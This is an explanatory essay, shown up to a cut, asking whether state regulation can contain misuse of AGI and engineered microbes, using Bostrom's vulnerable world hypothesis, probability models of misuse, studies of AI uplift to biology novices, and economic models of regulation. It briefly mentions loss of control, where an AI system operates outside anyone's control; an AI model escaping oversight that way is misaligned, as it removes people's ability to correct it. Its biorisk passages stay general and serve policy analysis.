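# Can state regulation contain the misuse of power from AGI and genetic engineering?

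## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that matches people across nearly the full range of cognitive work. Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. Each may be a transformative technology, meaning one that changes what people can do across much of society, as electricity did. Each could also let a single person, company or government do harm that once took thousands of people. The usual response to harm from a technology is state regulation, meaning binding rules that a government makes and backs with penalties. People have long disputed how far such rules can work against AGI and genetic engineering. One common position has six premises and a conclusion.

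1. Some technologies greatly raise what a single actor can do.
2. Over time, more actors get hold of them.
3. Some of these actors harm other people, on purpose or not.
4. State regulation is the main tool against that harm.
5. State regulation works only in part.
6. AGI and genetic engineering share the features on which this partial failure depends.

Conclusion: AGI and genetic engineering need state regulation, and state regulation will not suffice.

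No single author sets out the argument in this form. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for the first three premises in a magazine essay in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised that case in 2019 as the "vulnerable world hypothesis". The claim that regulation is essential but not enough comes from Mustafa Suleyman's *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an extract from the book *The Coming Wave*.

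The argument depends heavily on premise 6, which takes a generalisation about older technologies, that regulation works only in part, and extends it to AGI and genetic engineering. A reader could, for example, accept the earlier premises but reject the conclusion by arguing that AGI depends on so few chip factories and data centres that governments can watch it more easily than they ever watched handguns.

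### Two meanings of concentrated power

Writers who warn of "concentrated power" may mean either capability per actor or concentration of control. Capability per actor is how much good or harm one person, firm or state can do with a given technology. A hobbyist who runs a strong AI model on a home computer has gained capability, no matter how many other people run the same model. Concentration of control is how few actors hold the decisive use of a technology. For example, a handful of American companies own most of the hardware for advanced AI.

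AI shows that a capability can spread while control over it becomes more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are approximate because the data miss some chips. Few developers can afford to build a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. OpenAI, which rents most of its hardware, used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in December 2025, roughly 17 times its capacity two years before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

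Meanwhile the capability has spread. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capability. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers often tune small open models to the tests.

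Both trends are possible because training is the expensive step. Once a developer has paid for it and published the weights, another copy costs almost nothing.

It is less clear whether the gap will keep shrinking. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an argument that it will, at least on measures with a ceiling, such as a model's error in predicting text. In this argument, the richest developers' models approach the ceiling sooner, cheaper models follow, and eventually more computing power barely improves the scores of either. But a measure with a ceiling cannot show an advantage above it, so equal scores would not prove equal ability to do damage.

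The distinction matters for policy because concentrated control gives a regulator a choke point, which is a scarce material, machine, supplier or skill that the technology depends on. Five owners of data centres are easy to find and inspect, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The dangers also differ. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes between misuse for destruction, which he expects from individuals and small groups, and misuse for seizing power, which he expects from governments and other large actors and which worries him more. A law that confined advanced AI to a few licensed companies would leave fewer people able to attempt an attack with it, but it would also strengthen those companies and the government that issues the licences.

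### Misuse, accident and cumulative harm

In this debate, a side effect is harm to people other than the user of the technology, whether or not the user acts with malice.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to harm others or to take power over them, as when criminals write scam messages with an AI system. An accident is harm caused by people who did not intend it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes researchers who altered the mousepox virus and unintentionally made it lethal. Cumulative harm is the combined effect of many ordinary uses that are not wrongful individually. An employer breaks no rule by giving a junior writer's tasks to an AI system, but if thousands of employers do so, a generation of beginners may be unable to enter the trade. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes early signs of falling demand for such workers,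 but no signs of an effect on overall employment.

That assessment sorts the risks of AI in nearly the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions include loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and no human user is at fault in the ordinary sense. (The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" another meaning, large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which causes some confusion.)

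A penalty works differently in each case. The threat of a fine gives a company good reason to test its product, but it does little to deter a man who plans a massacre and expects to die in it, so a rule has to stop him earlier by keeping the means out of his reach. With cumulative harm, there is no offender to fine because every user obeyed the law. The government has to change what firms may sell, change the price of use, or help the people who are harmed.

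### The regulator's instruments and the meaning of containment

A government has five main instruments.

- A ban forbids a product or practice outright. The EU's AI Act prohibits uses of AI that pose an "unacceptable risk".
- A licence makes permission a condition of acting. A company may not sell a new medicine until the drug regulator approves it.
- A standard lays down how a product must perform or how its maker must work. Under the AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those that run basic infrastructure, must be secure, well documented and subject to human control.
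- A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish what it knows. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to make their safety practices public.
- Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. A carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes owes compensation to the people they injure.

Bans, licences and standards apply before anything has gone wrong. Liability also influences behaviour beforehand, because companies fear lawsuits, but only where the company at fault could pay for the damage, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Disclosure prevents little harm directly, but it is useful because legislators learn from it. Amodei, whose company supported both the Californian and the New York law, defends them for this reason, as a start that leaves room for stricter rules once the evidence shows which are justified.

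The purpose of all five is containment, which means keeping the harm from a technology below a stated level. Complete containment prevents every catastrophe, whereas partial containment makes catastrophes rarer. A law can achieve partial containment and still fall short of complete containment. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of catastrophe would happen on average once in 10 years without regulation and once in 100 years with it. The law then prevents nine in ten of these catastrophes. But if they occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of years between them. Over 50 years, regulation lowers that chance from about 99% to about 39%.

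This would be a fine result for factory explosions, but a 39% chance is intolerable for engineered epidemics that might each kill millions. Amodei is referring to this second kind of case when he writes that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Anyone who asks whether regulation "works" therefore has to say how bad the worst case is and how many such cases would be too many.

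Suleyman's use of the word falls between the two. He defines containment as interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms that constrain and control technology at every possible level. He rejects the idea of sealing a technology in a magic box, except perhaps for rogue malware or pathogens, and prefers to speak of guardrails, but he wants them to be strong enough, in theory, to stop a runaway catastrophe. That amounts to complete containment for the worst cases and partial containment for the rest. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he also used the term more narrowly, for the ability to set boundaries on an AI system and restrict its agency. Engineers have to achieve that inside each system, whereas state regulation is one of the mechanisms in his earlier, wider definition.

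### What AGI and genetic engineering are

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for them with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Nielsen defines AGI as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent person, or better. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general and that "cognitive" leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

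Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead, and his description is more demanding. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away, though it could also be much further off.

The argument requires no settled definition of AGI, only a system general enough to give skilled help with almost any plan, good or bad. A statute needs a more precise definition because a court must be able to tell whether the law applies, and "matches a well-educated adult" is a poor test of that. This is one advantage of a compute threshold, under which the law applies once a developer uses a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model.

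Genetic engineering covers activities with very different risks. Doctors can treat a patient by editing body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. In the sickle-cell therapy that British and American regulators approved in 2023, clinicians collect the patient's blood-forming stem cells, have them edited in a laboratory, and put them back. Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change passes to descendants, who had no chance to refuse it.

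Scientists can also make new kinds of organism, from crops that carry a gene from another species to microbes unlike anything in nature. Mirror life is an extreme and still hypothetical case. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror organism would be made of molecules of the opposite hand. Amodei explains that existing enzymes might be unable to break such an organism down, and it could then spread without limit. According to a 2024 scientific report, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades", but both their creation and their effects are substantially uncertain.

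Only some kinds of genetic engineering fit the argument well. An error in a body-cell therapy injures the patient, who agreed to the treatment, and drug regulators have long experience with such dangers. Heritable editing puts other people at risk, but slowly and one family at a time. A new or altered microbe can multiply and spread after its maker has lost track of it. Where the argument concerns mass harm, "genetic engineering" therefore has to mean mainly making or altering microbes.

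The likeness to AGI is also closest here. The weights of an AI model and the genome of a virus are both files that people can copy and send abroad in seconds. Both fields have so many beneficial uses that a general ban would do great damage, and both offer profit and strategic advantage to whoever leads. Suleyman judges how containable a technology is by a checklist of such features. One difference is that a genome file infects nobody until someone with equipment, materials and skill makes the virus from it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrain people who seek biological weapons.

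### From Joy to Suleyman

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. The essay was about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and secret knowledge, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. In a passage that Amodei quotes, he wrote that the new technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", and individuals and small groups would be able to use them. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase that Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* highlights. He feared self-replication at least as much, because an engineered organism or a molecular machine, unlike a bomb, might keep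 multiplying by itself.

Joy wanted to go further than regulation and have humanity relinquish certain technologies altogether, under a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called his essay a landmark but thought this proposal impractical. The doubt was sound, as talks on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, collapsed the following year. The article also doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime, citing "the relative failure of artificial intelligence", a reason that no longer holds.

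Joy had complained that the world was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) argued in reply that society supplies the brakes, through courts, markets, protest and regulation, and that people who extrapolate from the technology alone fail to see them. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium power and cars that ran on a reactor the size of a typewriter, but technical problems, cost, public concern and regulation got in the way. Biotechnology looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European opponents raised legal and regulatory obstacles and consumers turned against modified food. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars over contaminated crops.

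This is good evidence that Joy underrated institutions, but it is only about businesses. Unlike the "extreme individuals" in Joy's essay, businesses need customers, investors and permission to sell.

Suleyman considers the most hopeful version of the reply, that governments have already brought cars, planes and medicines under control and can do the same again. He answers that regulation is essential but "alone is not enough". He argues that regulators prepare for what they can anticipate, which tends to be the previous wave of technology. Rules do not stop motivated bad actors or accidents. They also do not change an open research system whose results nobody can predict, or provide an alternative to the immense financial rewards on offer. Each government wants to lead in the same technology it wants to restrain. His example is China, which closely restricts civilian AI but, according to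 the Western defence officials he has spoken to, accepts no meaningful barrier where national security is at stake. Regulation also does not show how countries might coordinate, at a time when treaties often fail.

The point about bad actors and accidents applies to every law, including laws against murder, and shows only that containment will be partial. The points about money and rivalry between states are stronger because they give a reason to expect that governments will write weak rules for these technologies in particular, or exempt their own armed forces from strong ones.

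Suleyman's proposals have met with less agreement than his diagnosis. In *AI's Wave*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) find the case against containment compelling but many of the ten steps that follow it naive. Suleyman calls for an Apollo programme on AI safety, but the reviewers think an international safety effort would be more like trying to end poverty than landing on the moon. They also ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development.

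Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, still sees a role for state regulation. "Regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word," he told CNBC in September 2026, as reported in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He described AI rules as the next step in the normal process by which industry, the public and Congress have made other products trustworthy. In 2023 he was less willing to treat the regulation of cars, planes and medicines as a precedent for AI.

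## Why more capable actors mean more misuse

If the first three premises of the argument are true, the risk of misuse grows with the number of actors who have a technology. A simple probability model shows how fast the risk grows and why it can keep growing even under a law that works well.

### A model of the risk

Let *n* be the number of actors who have the means to misuse a technology, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If the actors decide independently, the chance that none of them misuses it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

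1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is one in a million. With 10,000 actors, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 1%. With a million actors, it is about 63%.

Suppose a new law cuts *p* by 90%. The risk from a million actors falls to about 10% a year, but once there are ten million actors it returns to 63%, even if the law is still just as effective. When *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of misuses per year, so a tenfold rise in the number of actors cancels a tenfold cut in *p*. To keep the risk low, regulators have to keep reducing *p* as *n* grows, or stop *n* from growing.

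Nobody has measured *p*, and these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used the same formula to ask how long a civilisation would last if many people could end it. In this model, the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*np*) years. Sotos's later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), gives an example with *p* at one in a million. If 3,000 molecular biologists knew how to collapse civilisation, it would have a median of 231 years left, and if 30,000 did, 23 years. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

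To gauge how large *n* might become, Sotos searched a database of biomedical papers and found about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. Most of them do not engineer organisms, and none is known to be able to end civilisation, so the figure counts only potential actors.

The model can account for differences in how dangerous actors are by counting an actor with three times the usual *p* as three actors. A single person with a 10% chance of attacking in a given year therefore adds about as much risk as 100,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, so the number of laboratories or licence holders may be a poor measure of the danger. Uncertainty about the value of *p* can lower the estimated chance of misuse. Suppose experts think it equally likely that *p* is zero for everyone or two in a million for everyone. The average is still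 one in a million, but the chance of at least one misuse among a million actors is 43%, compared with 63% if *p* were known to be one in a million.

The independence assumption is more doubtful. Attackers imitate one another, join the same movements and react to the same wars. As an extreme case, suppose the million actors form 1,000 groups of 1,000, whose members either all attack or all abstain. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of any misuse in a year drops from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number of misuses is still one a year, because attacks now come a thousand at a time. Such clustering is better if a single misuse would already be a catastrophe, but worse if society could absorb isolated attacks and not a wave of them. Imitation may also raise *p* itself, since people learn from a first attack what is possible.

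### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the fullest philosophical treatment of these premises. It begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb from this idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

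In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, students would speculate about why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would be a huge task, and some people would hide theirs. Extortionists, nihilists or people who want to see what happens would destroy many cities. Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had one.

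The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. It holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
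- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Actors have diverse motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. By "devastation" he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

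The paper distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they differ in how much the number of actors matters.

| Type | Scenario | How the devastation happens | What the risk mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups cause mass destruction on purpose | The number of actors with the means |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A powerful actor, usually a state, has strong reasons to strike | The incentives of a few actors |
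| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each do slight damage for ordinary gain | The number of actors and their incentives |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden danger that its users misjudge | Bad luck and error |

The formula describes Type 1, where *n* is large and *p* is tiny, whereas Type 2a has a small *n* and a large *p*. If only one in a million leaders would launch a nuclear first strike, a handful of nuclear states would cause little concern. The danger arises when normal leaders have reason to strike, for example because a new sensor lets them find and destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines. Limiting a technology to a few states or companies therefore protects against Type 1 but may do nothing about Type 2a.

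Type 2b also needs many actors, but their motives are ordinary. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would commit a slightly harmful act for a private gain of less than 1% of income. In Type 0, everyone may mean well. Bostrom's example is the remote possibility that a physics experiment could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. A less dire miscalculation did occur in 1954, when American scientists expected a bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and it yielded 15.

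Within Type 1, ease of use and destructiveness can substitute for each other. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill also needs a year, but makes a germ that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years in this scenario, because only one team has to succeed to destroy it.

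In the model, small bombs cause devastation only when *np* reaches the hundreds, but the germ is already a grave danger when *np* is well below one. This is why the number of actors matters more for engineered microbes than for most weapons.

### How the number of actors grows

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) best describes the mechanism behind premise 2 for AI. A model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computation and how much performance each dollar buys. Performance per dollar keeps rising because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

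This has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance that a given budget buys, so everyone advances, including the leader. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each spending a constant amount. They assume that a certain capability, possibly a dangerous one, appears above a fixed level of performance.

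1. At the outset, nobody can reach that level.
2. After a round of efficiency gains, the large developer reaches it. The other two have also improved, but not enough.
3. After a further round, the company reaches it. The large developer has moved on to something better.
4. Eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the large developer and the company are both well past it.

Individuals never catch up with the leader, but this may not matter for misuse, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares the second task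 to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

The delay between the leader and the individual gives society some time to prepare, because people can see from the leader's models what everybody will soon be able to do. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". During it, software firms can repair weaknesses and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer but thinks nobody can extend it indefinitely. It may also be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models more dangerous.

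Pilz and colleagues assume at first that actors can use only the models they train themselves. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, individuals can use the model without waiting until they can train one themselves. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which leaves little time to reorganise a hospital's computer systems, let alone develop a vaccine.

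Publication helps weaker actors most, because stronger ones often have substitutes for what is released. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of such releases, shows that total risk can rise even as the gap between strong and weak actors narrows, since a release may make every attacker more capable. In computer crime, amateur hackers are still far less capable than the best state teams. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), widespread AI agents for hacking would narrow this gap, although it could stay wide if only a few providers offered such agents and restricted who could use them.

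Biology has also become more accessible. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing has made recipes for biological agents widely available, and that equipment for growing proteins and viruses sells online for a few hundred dollars.

### Have individuals become more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups have become able to do more damage. He replied to Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, before the paper appeared in a journal. Many people in the technology world were saying that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs and computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them.

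The post adds two remarks in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

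This is a good objection to the claim that history already shows the trend, but it is weaker against a forecast. Sandberg's point about support teams suggests that the old pattern would break with a weapon that needs no team because it copies itself, or with an AI system that does the team's work. A record of past deaths would also look reassuring until the first disaster. With 10,000 actors and *p* at one in a million, the chance of 30 years without any misuse is 74%.

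This reply could be made whatever the record showed, so believers in the trend should produce other evidence, such as tests of what people can do with the new tools. Hanson also worries that extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy. People can imagine disasters from too much government as readily as from too little, and it is hard to weigh one unlikely extreme against another.

### Skill and intent

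Another objection is that access was never the main obstacle to misuse. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), the biosecurity researcher David Manheim suggests first asking why terrorism is so rare. Most people don't want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon.

The largest experiment on the question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), supports this. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within the range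 of chance.

Other results of the trial were less reassuring. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. A pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion.

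When the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts, they found that the models had often given wrong advice, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Models make fewer such mistakes as they improve, and today's are far stronger than those of mid-2025. Better AI may therefore help novices more quickly than it would if they had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill.

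AI had already made a large difference to how well novices did on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat those with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help, so the human users apparently lowered the models' performance.

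Laboratory work still involves many steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (2026), points out that if seven steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%, and help with a few of them leaves it very low. But if AI helps with every step and raises each chance from 50% to 70%, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to 8%. It is higher still if the attacker can repeat failed steps. Automation may also remove some of the manual work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory.

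In the model, skill limits *n*, because only people who could carry out an attack count as actors, and intent determines *p*. Manheim observes that skill and intent seldom coincide, so *p* is low among experts. It may be higher among the people who could also carry out an attack if expertise were no longer necessary.

Suppose 10,000 experts could carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year. The annual risk of an attack is then 0.1%. If AI gives the same ability to a million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the risk rises to 63%. Amodei fears something like this when he writes that AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people.

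Forecasters expect a smaller change. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, evidently because they think other obstacles would remain. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the laboratory trial, argues that researchers should worry less about novices and more about experts, whom AI will help sooner and more dangerously. If so, growth in *n* matters less at first than growth in what each capable person can do (premise 1).

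### Politics and the apocalyptic residual

The formula treats *p* as a given, and Bostrom says little about where the apocalyptic residual comes from. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the residual's members are not a fixed group, because people are shaped by experience, and totalitarian rule is an important part of that experience. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

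If Ćirković is right, a government can reduce *p* by working against totalitarian movements and drawing people out of them. It can also increase *p* unintentionally. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance, meant to catch the residual, radicalises more people and so enlarges the residual.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type 1 risk by perhaps only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker, a thousand or a million. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers would rarely make the difference between disaster and survival. This estimate relies on very wide uncertainty, however. For a known technology with *np* at 0.01, halving *p* halves the annual risk.

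Surveillance would still do harm if it enlarged the residual, even if Bostrom is right that shrinking the residual would do little good. But the main evidence for the Ye Wenjie effect, in which repression breeds some people who want to destroy everything, is a novel. The effect is plausible, though nobody has shown how many such people it produces.

### Improvements in defence

Defenders get new technology as well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that societies typically adapt to a technology's risks over time, and recommends more work on adaptation alongside limits on what AI systems can do. In the model, a good defence reduces *n*, because an actor whose attack would fail no longer counts towards it.

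The performance effect favours defenders in some fields. The leading developers always have better models than a lone attacker, and can use them to find and fix software flaws before weaker models find them. This works only if the software's owners install the fixes in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that tools for detecting flaws also help attackers.

In biology the prospects are worse. The same assessment cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. One reason, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Sotos explains that unless people can be vaccinated in advance, defenders also have to detect an outbreak, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses,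 before the disease takes hold. They may then need a different remedy for the next agent.

Sotos's argument applies mostly to defences that target one agent at a time. Protective equipment, disease monitoring and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, which Toner suggests, could work against an agent that nobody has seen before. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up the discovery of vaccines and medicines, with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

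## Why the state is treated as the main tool

Premise 4 of the argument is that preventing harm is mainly the state's task, because only a state can lawfully compel every actor on its territory and a company has little reason to count harm to other people. These are good reasons to have state regulation. But it should be the main tool only if it also achieves more than private alternatives, such as scientists agreeing to hold back, insurers refusing to cover reckless firms, and companies regulating themselves.

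### The power to compel

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. Private bodies, by contrast, can penalize only people who deal with them. An employer can dismiss a scientist, a professional society can expel a member, and a cloud company can close an account.

A voluntary pledge binds only those who sign it, which is a serious weakness when most of the risk comes from a few actors. Suppose 100 laboratories could make a dangerous microbe, and 95 of them pledge not to. If all the laboratories were equally risky and the signatories kept their word, the pledge would remove 95% of the risk. But the laboratories that refuse to sign are probably riskier than the rest. If those five accounted for half the risk, the pledge would remove at most half of it. A law binds every laboratory in the country,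 although the police still have to find the ones that break it. Because national laws stop at the border, some people want treaties as well.

Even private agreements may need the state's permission. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and AI companies have asked for exemptions so they can agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

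### Harm to others and the company's calculation

An externality is a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it. Suppose a company can earn $10 million from a project that has a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $3 billion. The expected loss to others is $30 million, so society as a whole loses $20 million on average. The company goes ahead anyway because it doesn't bear the expected loss.

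| Rule | Company's expected gain if it goes ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10 million | Goes ahead |
| Liability, if the company owns $200 million | $8 million | Goes ahead |
| Tax equal to the expected loss | −$20 million | Stops |
| The same tax, with a $6 million safety system that cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1% | $1 million | Goes ahead safely |
| Ban | None | Stops, even with the safety system |

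Liability fails here because the company can lose only the $200 million it owns, and a 1% chance of losing that is an expected cost of just $2 million. A tax equal to the expected loss makes the company weigh the whole harm. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed this kind of tax as a general remedy in 1920. It also rewards safety, since the tax drops to $3 million once the safety system is in place.

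A ban does not require the government to estimate the loss precisely, but it also prevents safe versions of the project. It is still the better choice if nobody can tell safe versions from dangerous ones. A tax, like a fine, does little to deter a terrorist.

Ronald Coase, another economist, pointed out in 1960 that people can sometimes solve such problems by bargaining. If the people at risk paid the company, say, $15 million to abandon the project, both sides would gain. Millions of strangers who have never heard of the project cannot make such a deal the way two neighbours can. The externality argument is therefore strongest for harms spread over many people, including most of the harms that worry writers on AGI and engineered microbes.

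### A model of regulation when the danger is unknown

To set this kind of tax, the government has to know the risk, but at first nobody knows how risky a new technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt such a technology while people are still learning how dangerous it is.

In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. A disaster would do damage in every sector using the technology, and more damage the more capable the technology had become. Some of these sectors could not switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to drop language models even after it became clear that they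 harmed learning.

In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

In a simplified notation, a sector should switch to the new technology once:

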